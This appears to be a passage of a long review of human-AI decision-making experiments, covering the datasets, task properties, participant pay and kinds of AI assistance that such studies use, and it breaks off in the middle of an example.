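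People are poor at detecting deceptive reviews. Ott and colleagues first tried Mechanical Turk workers as judges, but some seemed to click at random to finish sooner. They then turned to three student volunteers, who each read 160 reviews and were right 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% of the time. Only the best did significantly better than chance. All three leaned towards calling reviews genuine, and one marked fewer than 12% as deceptive when half were. Judges did slightly better on the later negative reviews, at 61% compared with 57% for positive ones. The best classifier in the original paper was nearly 90% accurate.

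Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used the data in an experiment on AI assistance. They trained a simple model on 80% of the reviews and tested it on the other 320, where it was right 87% of the time. Each Mechanical Turk worker saw three examples and then judged 20 of the test reviews as genuine or deceptive. Depending on the condition, workers saw each review alone, with the model's ten most important words highlighted, with two similar reviews for comparison, or with the model's prediction. Some of those shown the prediction were also told the model's accuracy.

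Highlighting and examples without the prediction helped only slightly. The prediction alone raised accuracy by about 21% relative to the control group, and the prediction with a statement of the model's accuracy raised it by about 46%. Zhang and colleagues quote an accuracy of 51% for people without help in this experiment, which would put the accuracy with help at about 62% and 74%. Both are well below the 87% that participants would have reached by always following the model.

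The labels here are more reliable than in COMPAS, because the researchers know how the fake reviews were written. They are less sure that the other reviews are genuine, since choosing popular hotels and dropping first-time reviewers reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of including fakes. It is also unclear what the model detects. Ott and colleagues found that the deceptive reviews resembled imaginative writing, and that people who had not stayed at a hotel were less specific about its layout. A model that learns these signs can recognise a worker inventing a hotel stay for a dollar. It might do much worse with a professional who has visited the hotel, or with a fake review written by a language model, which the 2011 collection could not include.

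Lai and Tan acknowledge such limits. They warn against reading too much into the model's high accuracy, and note that someone could post a word-for-word copy of a genuine review as a fake, which no reader could detect from the text. They defend the task as a "sandbox" for studying how people use a model's help on something they find difficult. The Chicago reviews work well for that purpose, but they provide much less evidence about how to protect people from deception online.

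### Why the same data keep returning

Lai and colleagues argue that researchers choose tasks largely based on which datasets are available. The recidivism, income and deception datasets are all easy to obtain and large enough to train a simple model and hold some cases back for testing. The deception dataset has 1,600 reviews, and the other two have thousands of cases. Each case fits on a screen and has a recorded yes-or-no answer. A researcher who started from court archives or tax records would have to negotiate access, clean the data and wait for outcomes.

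None of the datasets for these three tasks was created to study how people make decisions. ProPublica collected the recidivism data to audit a commercial tool, Ott and colleagues built the deception data to train a classifier, and the Adult income data became a standard test for learning algorithms. Lai and colleagues point out that popular datasets of this kind may not reflect the needs of realistic decision support.

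Public interest, rather than the availability of data, could explain why recidivism is studied so often, since the ProPublica article drew many researchers to the subject. The survey's comparison with hiring suggests that public interest is not enough on its own. Hiring algorithms have also caused public alarm, yet the survey found relatively little research on AI assistance in human resources, which it attributes to a lack of datasets. This is only one comparison, however, and researchers can run experiments without a dataset. The Gomez supplement includes two 2022 papers on screening job applicants, one of which used a simulated AI, and Gomez and colleagues report that 39 of their 105 papers used simulated models. But a researcher who invents the applicants has no record of how well they later did in the job, and so has to decide what counts as a good choice.

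Once a dataset is popular, comparison with earlier work becomes a reason to keep using it. For example, the fairness paper *Beyond Incompatibility* accepts the concerns that Bao and colleagues raised and states that COMPAS has no reliable ground truth, but still reports results on COMPAS because the method it improves on was originally tested there. Researchers who run experiments with people are also tempted to reuse popular datasets, but they gain less from it because experiments on the same dataset can still address different questions.

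### Are these toy tasks?

The domain counts in the two surveys give only limited support to the view that this is research on toy tasks. The table below counts a paper with tasks in two domains once in each, which gives 88 entries for Lai and colleagues and 108 for Gomez and colleagues.

| Domain | Lai and colleagues | Gomez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 8 (9%) | 26 (24%) |
| Generic | 6 (7%) | 20 (19%) |
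| Finance and business | 15 (17%) | 15 (14%) |
| Artificial | 9 (10%) | 14 (13%) |
| Law | 12 (14%) | 6 (6%) |
| Leisure | 13 (15%) | 1 (1%) |

Artificial tasks, which researchers make up to explore a particular question, account for less than 15% in both surveys. Some of the other differences come from how each team searched for papers, as with healthcare, or from how it labeled tasks. For example, Lai and colleagues file predictions about speed dating under leisure, while Gomez and colleagues file them under social media.

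The three recurring tasks are also less common in the later survey, where they appear in 8 of 105 papers (about 8%), down from 22% in the earlier one. The supplement lists four papers that use recidivism, two that use income and three that use fake reviews, with one paper using both recidivism and income. Selection explains part of the drop, since only three of the 11 recidivism and bail papers in the earlier list appear to be in the later one. Researchers' preferences may also have changed, as none of the recidivism papers in the Gomez corpus is from 2022 or 2023, although *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* shows that such experiments continued outside it.

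The label "toy" fits healthcare tasks worst. Of the 26 rows that the supplement files under healthcare alone, 25 are for tasks that it codes as requiring expertise, such as reading chest X-rays, classifying sleep stages or grading brain tumours. The label fits the generic tasks better. Gomez and colleagues describe these as low-effort for humans, and researchers have mostly used them as benchmarks for AI. People have little use for advice on whether a photograph contains an animal, for example, because they can already see the answer.

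A domain label describes the subject of the cases, and a serious subject can come with a very simple decision. The supplement classifies predicting whether a passenger survived the Titanic as "artificial" and predicting a census respondent's income as "finance/business". In both tasks, a participant looks at a few attributes of a real person from a historical record and guesses a recorded yes-or-no fact about them, so even the income task involves no financial decision. Roughly one task in eight is a "toy" task if the term means that the cases are invented. If it means that the participant's answer has none of the consequences or trade-offs of the real decision, the term also covers the income task, most recidivism experiments and much else that the surveys classify under real-world domains. Lai and colleagues similarly call the focus on high-stakes domains worrying if the participants, consequences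 and context do not match reality.

Simple tasks also have advantages. Lai and colleagues note that lay people can do artificial tasks without training and that researchers can control for confounding factors, although the results may not generalise. Two teams in their corpus asked participants to predict what food an alien would like, to test which kinds of explanation people can follow. Participants have no prior beliefs about aliens' tastes, so differences between conditions are easier to attribute to the explanations. In a recidivism experiment, participants bring their own views about crime, race and punishment, so they may respond differently to the same explanation for reasons the researchers did not measure.

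Invented material also lets researchers set the AI's accuracy exactly, as one team did with the jellybean task, and ensures that the labels are correct. Researchers studying how people read explanations may therefore learn more from a task about aliens than from COMPAS, where the labels are doubtful and the participants aren't judges. An experiment meant to inform courts needs to be more like the bail trial, with judges who have to decide what to do with the defendant.

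## Task properties, participants and payment

Tasks from the same domain can have little in common. In healthcare, for example, Lai and colleagues found experiments on diagnosing cancer and others on annotating medical notes. They therefore suggest using four properties of a task to judge whether a result is likely to hold elsewhere: its risk, the expertise it requires, its subjectivity, and whether it involves emulation or discovery. They do not claim that the list is complete, and Salimzadeh and colleagues later proposed comparing tasks by complexity.

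### The four properties

Risk covers the stakes of a decision and its potential impact on society. It could change how people use advice because checking advice takes effort, which is more worthwhile when a mistake would have serious consequences. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to accept wrong advice when it could lead them to send an unprofessional email to their boss than when they are labeling the sentiment of a tweet.

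The expertise a task requires affects whether a person can tell that the AI's advice is wrong. A pathologist may notice that a model has misread a cancer image, but most other people could not. Expertise in the subject is separate from expertise in machine learning, so the same pathologist might understand the image but misinterpret the model's confidence score. Lai and colleagues point out that risky tasks usually require expertise too, which makes the effects of risk and expertise hard to separate. If people use advice differently in a cancer task and a music task, either could be the reason.

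What researchers can measure depends on whether the task is subjective. Whether a recommended song is good depends on the listener, so researchers have no recorded answer to score the decision against, and "following wrong advice" has no clear meaning. AI can still help people with such decisions. Researchers can also make a subjective task objective, for instance by asking which film earned the most at the box office, but then they no longer study how people choose a film to watch. Most tasks in the survey are objective, because the field has mainly tried to improve people's performance.

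Whether a task involves emulation or discovery affects how people can check the AI. In an emulation task, such as naming the object in a photograph, participants can usually check a prediction by looking. If AI help raises their accuracy, it may only be correcting careless mistakes by inattentive crowd workers. In a discovery task, participants may do little better than chance on their own, and the model may have found a pattern they would never have noticed. They then have to decide whether this surprising pattern is real or an accident of the training data. An explanation that works well as a reminder in an emulation task may be useless as evidence for that decision.

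Some discovery tasks don't need experts, and emulation tasks can be hard. Lai and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a heart rate is abnormal, which takes medical knowledge but is an emulation task because doctors set the standard. Choosing the best treatment for a cancer patient is a discovery task because the outcome depends on biological processes that doctors don't control.

### Task complexity

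Salimzadeh and colleagues define complexity by what a task demands, regardless of who does it. They adapted a framework that Robert Wood proposed in the 1980s, which has three parts. Component complexity is the number of distinct pieces of information, or cues, that a person has to process. Coordinative complexity is the number of steps. Dynamic complexity is how much the cues or steps change during the task. Wood combined them as a weighted sum,

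$$TC = \alpha\, TC_{\text{component}} + \beta\, TC_{\text{coordinative}} + \gamma\, TC_{\text{dynamic}}$$

but nobody knows what the weights should be, so Salimzadeh and colleagues report the three scores separately.

In their example, a recidivism task, participants see eight cues: a defendant's race, gender, age, number of earlier offences, charge, degree of charge and days in custody, and the model's prediction. The task has three steps, in which participants make a first decision, look at the prediction and make a final decision. Nothing changes during the task, so the dynamic score is 0.

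AI assistance adds to the complexity of a task under these rules. A prediction, a confidence score and a statement of the model's accuracy each count as one cue. A counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have to change for the model to reverse its prediction, counts as two. If an interface also shows how $n$ features relate to each other, every combination counts, for a total of $2^n - 1$ cues. If participants can change the features and watch the prediction respond, the difference between the largest and smallest number of cues becomes the dynamic score:

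$$2^n - 1 - n$$

With seven features, this comes to 120. Salimzadeh and colleagues use an experiment with seven versions as an illustration. This rule gives one version a dynamic score of 120 and the others 0, which surely overstates the difference, since no participant examines 120 combinations of features.

The step count has a different problem. It describes a single decision in the recidivism example, but the coding rules also count every case as a step. An experiment with 30 cases scores 30, and one with bail decisions for 50 cases scores 100. The highest score, 420, went to an experiment with 210 questions about quality control in a glass factory. Coordinative complexity therefore mostly measures session length. That may well matter, because tired participants perform worse, but doubling the number of cases doesn't make each decision more complex.

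The team applied these rules to 127 papers published in human-computer interaction venues between January 2019 and August 2022. Researchers had considered complexity when designing the tasks in very few of these papers. The average component score was 6.9 cues, excluding the 12% of tasks that the team treated as outliers, which scored from 24 to 132. About a third of tasks had fewer than five cues, 40% had five to nine, and 26% had more. Over 93% of the simplest tasks were low-stakes and needed no special knowledge. The most complex tasks tended to be high-stakes and to require expertise, apart from some recommendation tasks that took many user preferences into account. Complexity is therefore confounded with risk and expertise, which are also confounded with each other.

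Task complexity could lead people to accept more of an AI's advice, because a person with too much information may need the AI more or may find it harder to notice the AI's mistakes. The few experiments that varied complexity had mixed results. Bansal and colleagues found that people working with AI performed worse as the number of visible features rose, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that participants who saw more features had trouble detecting the model's errors. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no difference in performance between two levels of complexity, which they attributed to learning during the task.

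### Recidivism and films on all five properties

The table compares predicting reoffending with recommending films, the two tasks Salimzadeh and colleagues use as an example of a difficult comparison. The complexity scores are the ones they gave the two experiments they cite.

| Property | Predicting recidivism | Choosing a recommended film |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | High in a real court | Low |
| Required expertise | Legal or professional experience | None beyond knowing one's own taste |
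| Subjectivity | Objective, at least in hindsight | Subjective |
| Emulation or discovery | Discovery | Neither, because there is no ground truth |
| Complexity (cues, steps, dynamic score) | 10, 64, 32 | 2, 4, 0 |

If researchers added a short explanation to the film recommendations and people accepted more of them, this could be a good result. Viewers know their own taste better than anyone else does, have only two pieces of information to consider, and lose an evening at most if the film is bad. If the same kind of explanation made people accept more predictions about defendants, it would help only when the predictions were right. Participants would have ten cues to weigh, little ability to check the model, and no experience of what reoffenders are like, so the explanation might simply make them more willing to believe the model's mistakes.

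Researchers who find that a warning reduces over-reliance in a recidivism task also cannot test whether it does so in a film recommendation task, because nobody has recorded which film recommendations were wrong.

Even among recidivism experiments, the component scores range from 8 to 132. The experiment with the highest score also included loan decisions and displayed 18 variables, some in scatter plots.

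### Why laboratory decisions carry little risk

Lai and colleagues conclude that most experiments are about high-stakes domains, but Salimzadeh and colleagues rated 54.8% of tasks as low-stakes, 39.7% as high-stakes and the rest as both. The two teams covered different papers, and Salimzadeh and colleagues rated individual tasks rather than whole domains. For example, Lai and colleagues treat finance, which includes property prices, as a mostly high-stakes domain, while Salimzadeh and colleagues list house price prediction as low-stakes. Salimzadeh and colleagues' ratings are uncertain because about two-thirds of the studies did not state how risky the task was meant to be. Their paper also lists predicting the nutritional content of food as high-stakes in a table but describes it as low-risk in the text.

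Whichever rating is right, it describes the real decision, not the participant's situation. In a typical recidivism experiment, participants judge defendants whose cases ended years ago, so their answers don't affect the defendants. Participants themselves usually risk only a little money or time. In the income experiment, with its 5-cent reward and 2-cent penalty, bad advice could cost a participant at most 7 cents per case.

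This is a serious problem for studies of trust. Lai and colleagues cite Jacovi and colleagues, who argue that researchers can only manipulate and evaluate trust in high-stakes situations, where the person is vulnerable. On this view, a participant who gives the AI a high trust rating after 20 laboratory bail decisions has expressed an opinion about the system without depending on it for anything. Their behaviour is also hard to interpret, since they may have accepted the predictions because they believed them or because agreeing was the fastest way to finish.

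The argument is weaker if trust is an attitude, because a person can have an attitude without taking a risk, as when someone trusts a surgeon they never expect to need. The questionnaire then measures something real, but the experiment can't show whether the attitude would last if a mistake had consequences.

Researchers have tried to create stakes artificially. In one study that Salimzadeh and colleagues describe, participants checked requests to run software on company computers. In the high-stakes version, the researchers told them that a malicious hacker was targeting them, and in the low-stakes version that they would be invited to a party if they did well. Other researchers take away more money for a wrong answer than they pay for a right one.

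It is unclear how well this works. Kaur and colleagues cite one experiment in which the amount of money at stake had no effect on laypeople's trust in a model, within the limited range tested, and another in which rewards affected over-reliance. These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different tasks and measured different things. Neither experiment involved stakes close to those of a bail decision.

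Financial incentives also put the risk on the wrong person, because a crowd worker who follows bad advice loses a few cents, whereas most of the harm from a judge following bad advice falls on the defendant or the public. A larger penalty might make participants more careful, but it would not reproduce the experience of being responsible for someone else. These experiments are therefore more convincing as tests of whether attentive people can recognise bad advice than as measures of how much a judge would trust it.

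### Who takes part

Gomez and colleagues report in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* that 60 of 108 evaluations (56%) used non-experts, even though many of the tasks came from specialised fields. The team's template records the expertise a task requires, but the paper does not mention a separate entry for the participants' background. Some or all of the 60 evaluations may therefore have used tasks that anyone can do, rather than giving specialist tasks to lay people.

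Raees and Papangelis recorded participants' expertise directly. Of the 22 papers they reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. In 45% of the papers, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise, and half of the papers acknowledged such limitations. These percentages may not hold for the whole field because the corpus is small and specialised. Using crowd workers still often seems reasonable, because if about ten papers had a mismatched task, around half of the 20 lay studies used tasks that suited their participants.

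Researchers prefer lay participants largely because they cost less and are easier to recruit than experts. The studies in that review had 309 participants on average, and recruiting that many radiologists would be very hard. According to Salimzadeh and colleagues, studies that need experts tend to have fewer participants, while researchers who use crowd workers often simplify the task or replace it with a more familiar one.

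Researchers can test how much expertise matters by giving experts and non-experts the same task. For *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a team at Carnegie Mellon University asked 95 people, some of them experienced tutors, to evaluate tutors' responses with help from GPT-4 models. The non-tutors followed the advice more consistently, which raised their accuracy, especially when the AI was right. The experienced tutors often overrode correct suggestions and so missed some of the benefit. People with AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

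An experiment with only non-tutors would have overstated how much the system helps tutors. But the result also depends on the AI's accuracy, which was generally high in this task. With a weak model, the non-tutors' habit of following its advice would have hurt them, and the tutors' scepticism might have helped them. Researchers also can't randomly assign tutoring experience, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affected how they used advice.

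*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a paper on AI systems that sometimes decline to give advice, describes the same pattern in research by Logg and colleagues, in which professional forecasters used algorithmic advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. More generally, it says that experts tend to under-rely on AI and novices tend to over-rely, but it counts as an "expert" anyone who considers themselves knowledgeable, with or without credentials. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on personalised AI advice, reports that people who overestimated their own performance under-relied on an accurate AI, so a study that classifies people by perceived expertise may partly be measuring overconfidence.

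Experts do not always resist advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* also cites research in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they initially disagreed with it strongly. In another experiment, radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, but the label did not change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice. A researcher who only asked for their opinions would have wrongly predicted a difference in behaviour. Probably no single correction would turn crowd workers' results into experts' results.

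### How researchers pay participants

Kaur and colleagues reviewed payment in 97 papers, all of which used crowd workers. They extracted every passage about pay or motivation and grouped them into themes. Two of the three team members had also worked on the survey of task complexity.

Of the 97 papers, 83 mention base pay, which participants receive for completing the study, and 52 mention a bonus. Both appear in 47 papers, and 5 mention only a bonus. The review lists 41 papers with only base pay, but this must be a mistake, since 83 minus 47 is 36. Eight papers don't mention payment.

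Bonuses take several forms:

| Type of bonus | Example from the reviewed papers |
|---|---|
| Payment for each correct answer | 5 cents for each correctly labeled review |
| Payment above a threshold | $5 if overall accuracy is above 65% |
| Payment that shrinks with the error | 50 cents for a forecast within 5 percentiles, falling by 10 cents for each further 5 |
| Payment for completion | 25 cents for filling in a survey |
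| Payment that depends on luck | $1 if the answer to one randomly chosen case is correct |

Performance bonuses are the most common, and they are usually based on accuracy. A few researchers used a scoring formula designed to reward honest probability estimates. The random $1 bonus also rewards accuracy, although the reviewers classify it as luck-based. Someone who gets 80% of cases right has an 80% chance of winning it, so they earn more on average than someone who gets 60% right.

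Researchers rarely explain how they chose the amounts they pay participants. Some cite the minimum wage or the recruitment platform's recommendation, and some used a pilot study to estimate how long the task would take, but most simply state a figure. Kaur and colleagues report that 83 of 97 papers don't explain their base pay, but 83 is the number of papers that mention base pay at all, including those that explain it. The number of papers with unexplained base pay is therefore lower, and the review doesn't provide it.

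Papers report even less about the effects of payment. In 36 papers, the researchers give a purpose for the incentives, such as simulating stakes or keeping participants attentive. Only 12 discuss how incentives might have affected the results, and 5 describe how participants learned about the scheme. In one of those 5, participants had to answer a question about the rewards before they could start. In another, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive a $2 bonus for thoroughness, then paid it to everyone.

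A bonus can also encourage cheating. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants from the recruitment platform Prolific received £2.25 plus up to £3 for performance. The researchers rejected 35 of 293 submissions for violations such as trying to access the solutions stored behind the interface. People might have cheated under flat pay too, but they would have had less to gain.

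### What flat pay and bonuses reward

Suppose a study uses the payment scheme from the first row of the table, with $2.50 in base pay and 5 cents for each correct answer. Participants judge whether each of 20 hotel reviews is fake. Half of them are, and the AI classifies 16 of the 20 correctly. A participant could click at random, accept every prediction, or read each review carefully and use the AI as a second opinion. Assume that either of the first two strategies takes 4 minutes for the whole task and that careful reading takes 20.

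| Strategy | Time | Correct answers | Flat pay | Flat pay plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click at random | 4 minutes | 10 | $2.50 | $3.00 |
| Accept every prediction | 4 minutes | 16 | $2.50 | $3.30 |
| Read carefully | 20 minutes | 17 | $2.50 | $3.35 |

Under flat pay, participants earn the same amount with any of the three strategies, so a participant who cares only about money will choose one of the fast ones. It makes no difference to them whether they use the AI.

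With the bonus, accepting every AI prediction earns participants 30 cents more than clicking at random and takes no longer. Reading carefully earns only 5 cents more than accepting every prediction and takes another 16 minutes, which works out to about 19 cents an hour. The bonus therefore rewards participants for copying the AI and gives them almost no reason to check it. If the researchers then reported high over-reliance, their payment scheme could be part of the cause.

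Researchers could instead pay extra for correct answers when the AI is wrong. If they paid 50 cents for each correct answer on the four reviews the AI gets wrong and nothing for the other 16, the careful reader, who catches three of the AI's mistakes, would earn a bonus of $1.50, and the participant who copies the AI would earn nothing. But a participant who contradicts the AI every time would earn $2.00 while getting the other 16 reviews wrong. If researchers kept paying 5 cents for each correct answer on those 16, the careful reader, who gets 14 of them right, would earn $2.20, compared with $2.00 for the participant who always contradicts the AI and 80 cents for the one who copies it.

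Real participants don't care only about money. In the income experiment, people would have earned more by always accepting the model's answer, and they often didn't. Some want to do the task well, some enjoy it, and some overrate their own judgement. The example shows which behaviour a payment scheme encourages, and the effect is likely to be strongest for people who do many such studies for a living.

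### The Incentive-Tuning Framework

Kaur and colleagues propose a procedure for designing payment, the Incentive-Tuning Framework, with five steps:

1. Decide what the incentives are for and which behaviour they should encourage.
2. Set a fair base pay, taking into account the difficulty of the task, the minimum wage and the results of a pilot study.
3. Decide whether to offer a bonus and, if so, how large it should be, what it should reward and how performance translates into money.
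4. Ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and whether it motivated them.
5. Consider how the scheme may have affected the results.

They also provide a public repository of schemes from earlier papers and a template for reporting the first three steps, including the average and median amounts participants received.

Kaur and colleagues tried the framework on two published studies. In the first, on hate speech detection, participants judged 40 cases for £9 an hour, with no bonus. The study was about how people value a machine's decisions, so rewarding accuracy would have made little sense. Kaur and colleagues recommend a small flat bonus for passing questions that check whether participants understood the instructions. They considered penalties because hate speech is a high-risk subject, but decided against them.

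The second study was about planning trips at three levels of complexity. Participants earned £8 an hour plus 20 pence for each accurate answer, and their performance declined on the more complex tasks. Kaur and colleagues note that the decline could have come from lower motivation as well as from complexity, since harder tasks took more effort for the same pay. Paying more for harder tasks would help to rule this out, but participants might find it unfair. The researchers also considered higher bonuses for correct answers when the AI was wrong, but rejected the idea because they wanted to observe how people rely on AI of their own accord, and the bonus would have paid participants for the behaviour under study.

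Kaur and colleagues did not rerun either experiment with the revised payment, so their recommendations rest on reasoning about what would motivate participants.

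## What the studies count as AI assistance

Two experiments with the same task, participant pool and payment scheme can still test different things if they give people different kinds of AI assistance. Lai and colleagues count the AI's answer as assistance, along with, for example, a statement of how accurate the model is or a 30-second wait before the answer appears.

### Four groups of assistance elements

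Lai and colleagues sort these features into predictions, information about a prediction, information about the model or its training data, and a last group for workflow and user control. An invented model of house prices shows how the groups differ. Suppose that it estimates a price in dollars as

$$\text{price} = 50{,}000 + 2{,}000 \times \text{area} - 5{,}000 \times \text{distance}$$

where area is in square metres and distance is the number of kilometres to the nearest school. For a house of 110 square metres that is 4 kilometres from a school, the estimate is $250,000.

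| Group | What a participant could see for this house | An experiment from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | An estimate of $250,000 | A system picks out the ingredient with the most calories in a meal and suggests a replacement |
| Information about the prediction | A note that the size of the house raised the estimate by $40,000 | A COVID-19 chatbot tells users which symptoms and contacts led to its advice |
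| Information about the model or its data | A note that the model considers only size and distance to a school | People judging a recidivism model see its accuracy and its false positive rate |
| Workflow and user control | The estimate, but only after the participant has named a price | People move a slider so that a system for spotting meeting requests in emails misses fewer of them but raises more false alarms |

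The $40,000 in the table is an example of local feature importance, which measures how much each fact about a case contributed to the prediction. In a simple model, you can calculate it directly from the formula. If the average house has 90 square metres and is 2 kilometres from a school, the model values it at $220,000. The house in the example is 20 square metres larger, which adds $40,000, and 2 kilometres further from a school, which subtracts $10,000, so the model values it at $30,000 more than the average house.

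Deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers, have no short formula that a person could read, so researchers estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's prediction from its inputs and outputs. One method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. Another, SHAP, averages how much a feature changes the prediction over all the orders in which the features could be added. Zhang and colleagues used SHAP for the bar chart in their second income experiment.

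Researchers can also explain the same estimate by showing similar cases, such as three comparable houses with their sale prices, so that participants can form a view without following the model's arithmetic. Another option is a counterfactual, such as that the estimate would be $270,000 if the house were 10 square metres larger. A confidence score or a price range indicates the model's uncertainty, but it helps only if it is reliable, so that predictions with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Lai and colleagues point out that some deep learning models are overconfident, and they found little discussion of whether the scores in these experiments were reliable or whether participants understood them.

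Researchers have studied some of these elements far more than others. According to the survey's table, about 30 papers show local feature importance, 12 show a confidence score for a classification, 11 show similar cases and 6 show counterfactuals. Only one shows the uncertainty of a numerical estimate such as a price. Participants were told how accurate the model is in only five papers. In Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive reviews, adding one sentence about accuracy more than doubled the benefit of showing the prediction. Lai and colleagues complain that researchers often choose an element because a new explanation technique is available, not because decision makers need it. The counts fit that complaint quite well, since stating a model's accuracy needs no new technique.

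Lai and colleagues also found that most experiments vary only one or a few elements, so little is known about how the elements work together. For instance, a confidence score might matter less to someone who can already see three similar houses.

The group for workflow and user control is less coherent than the others. It includes real forms of help, such as letting people correct the system or ask for advice only when they want it. But it also includes conditions of the experiment, such as how accurate the model is, whether participants learn the correct answers, and whether the advice is presented as coming from a person or a machine. A reader who counts the rows of the table will therefore overestimate how many kinds of help researchers have tested.

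### Experiments that show no prediction

Lai and colleagues list 16 papers under "no prediction shown" and give two reasons for leaving the prediction out. Some researchers want to know what people think of a model and don't need them to complete a decision. Others want to leave as much of the decision as possible to the person.

The papers on the list study quite different kinds of assistance. Cai and colleagues built a tool that finds images similar to the one a pathologist is examining for prostate cancer. The pathologist can mark which parts of the image matter and search again. The tool never names a diagnosis, but its results are evidence for one, so it assists the decision in the ordinary sense.

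Anik and Bunt gave participants a detailed description of a model's training data and asked whether the model was fair and whether they trusted it, so participants were assessing a system that might assist somebody else. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a proxy task, in which people guessed a model's output or whether it would be correct. Friedler and colleagues showed participants simple models as diagrams or worksheets and asked what the model would do if one input changed.

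Of these four, only the image search could show that people decide better with help. The other three test whether people understand or approve of information that a system might provide. Understanding matters because people can hardly make good use of an explanation they misunderstand, but they could understand one and still make the same decision as before.

The list is also unreliable as a count. One of its 16 papers, about spotting defective objects, also appears in the same table among the papers that show yes-or-no predictions. The list omits two papers, by Buçinca and colleagues and by Lai and Tan, that Lai and colleagues cite to illustrate the reasons for hiding predictions. This is probably because the table classifies whole papers, while researchers often show the prediction in one condition and hide it in another, as Lai and Tan did.

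### Real and simulated AI

In *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, Gomez and colleagues count simulated systems in 39 of the 105 papers they reviewed, deep learning models in 34, and simpler models, such as regressions and decision trees, in 35. Some papers used more than one kind, so the counts add up to slightly more than 105.

Simulated AI is much more common in some tasks than in others. The survey's supplement lists it for 12 of the 14 papers on artificial tasks, but for only 5 of the 26 on healthcare, where 15 used deep learning. In the earlier survey by Lai and colleagues, 11 of the 63 papers in the table of models (17%) used a simulated AI, compared with 37% in the later survey. Simulation may have become more popular, but the gap could also come from the surveys' different rules for including papers.

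According to Lai and colleagues, researchers have used simulation to control how often the AI errs, choose which kinds of error it makes, and compare styles of explanation. Simulation also saves researchers the work of building a model.

Simulated mistakes may differ from real ones. Suppose that participants answer 20 yes-or-no questions, of which they would get 14 right alone, and that the AI gets 16 right. If the researchers scatter the AI's four errors at random, an average of 1.2 will fall on questions that the participant would also get wrong. At least one of the two is right on all the other questions, so a participant who always knew which one to believe would score 94% on average.

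A real model may fail on the same blurred images and unusual cases that confuse people. Suppose it gets four of 20 questions wrong, and all four are among the six that a participant would get wrong. Even a participant who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own answer would score only 80%, the same as the AI alone, so no interface could produce human-AI synergy. Two studies could therefore report an AI with 80% accuracy but differ greatly in how much a person could add to it.

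Simulated explanations raise a similar problem. A person who writes an explanation for a wrong answer will usually make it sound sensible, whereas a real method might highlight obviously irrelevant words, which would reveal the mistake. Lai and colleagues warn that hand-made explanations can differ from what existing methods produce, and ask researchers to justify them.

In studies that simulate the AI, participants also respond to the name the researchers chose for it. According to the supplement, different teams introduced a simulated system as a "robot", "ShapeBot", a "computer" and a "machine vision algorithm". The last of these studies used no machine vision, so its participants' feelings about the algorithm came from the name, the advice they saw, and their prior beliefs about such systems.

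Using a real model doesn't make an experiment realistic in every respect. More of the papers in the earlier survey used simple models than deep ones, partly because simple models are easier to train and explain. Participants can learn accurately how a regression works by seeing its coefficients, but nobody can give them a comparable account of a deep network. Results about explanations of simple models may therefore not apply to deep ones.

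### Building blocks and interaction patterns

Lai and colleagues group AI assistance by what people receive, while Gomez and colleagues describe the order of actions. Besides "predict", "display", "decide" and "delegate", their list of actions, or building blocks, includes "provide" (answer a side question that bears on the decision), "request" (ask for an answer or for information), "collect" (hand over facts about the case) and "modify" (change something the other party produced). They derived seven patterns from the sequences of these actions.

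| Pattern | What happens | Sequences (of 131) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first assistance | The AI's answer appears together with the case, and the person decides | 67 |
| AI-follow assistance | The person answers, sees the AI's answer and can revise | 28 |
| Request-driven AI assistance | The person has to ask for the AI's answer or for supporting information | 25 |
| Secondary assistance | The AI supplies relevant information that is not itself an answer | 16 |
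| User-guided interactive adjustments | The person changes the inputs or corrects the AI's output | 9 |
| Delegation | The person or the AI hands the decision to the other, or keeps it | 9 |
| AI-guided dialogic user engagement | The AI asks for information, the person replies, and the AI then gives its answer | 6 |

The counts add up to more than 131 because one sequence can contain several patterns. In ten sequences, for example, participants had to request the AI's answer but didn't have to give their own first, so both the AI-first and request-driven labels apply. An eighth category, "Others", covers arrangements such as experiments with a third party or with continuous advice during a video.

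In about half of the sequences, people saw the AI's answer before they could form their own. The AI's answer usually came with supporting information, in 81% of the AI-first cases and 68% of the AI-follow cases.

Some of the more interactive patterns are less interactive than their names suggest. Of 14 request-driven sequences, only three made requesting the AI's answer optional. In the other 11, participants had to press the button to continue, so the design only delayed the advice. The effect of a participant's adjustments also varies. In some experiments, the person changes an input and immediately sees a new prediction, such as a new estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend. In others, the system stores the person's corrections to improve the model later, so they don't affect the current decision.

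Delegation can go from the person to the AI or from the AI to the person. In one stock investment experiment, participants could hand part of their money to the AI without seeing how it would use the money. In other experiments, the AI chose which cases to leave to the person.

Secondary assistance is the hardest category to delimit, and the figure of 16 depends on judgements about what belongs in it. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a system that rates a pregnant woman's risk of gestational diabetes as low or high, which they treat as information and not as a solution. But a clinician who reads "high risk" has learned most of what a predicted diagnosis would convey, and Lai and colleagues mention health risk scores as an ordinary case of a prediction. In the supplement, a tool that labels chest X-rays as normal or abnormal counts as secondary assistance, even though the task is to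 classify chest X-rays.

The patterns are also unevenly spread across tasks. In generic tasks, such as naming objects in photographs, Gomez and colleagues found 21 AI-first sequences and only 2 AI-follow ones. In artificial tasks, they found 7 AI-first and 8 AI-follow. Differences in results between these two kinds of task may therefore partly reflect differences in sequence. Secondary assistance appears mostly in tasks that need expertise, which account for 11 of its 16 instances.

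### One case under three patterns

In the income experiment, the model might predict that the 50-year-old manager earns more than $50,000, while a participant deciding alone would have guessed less.

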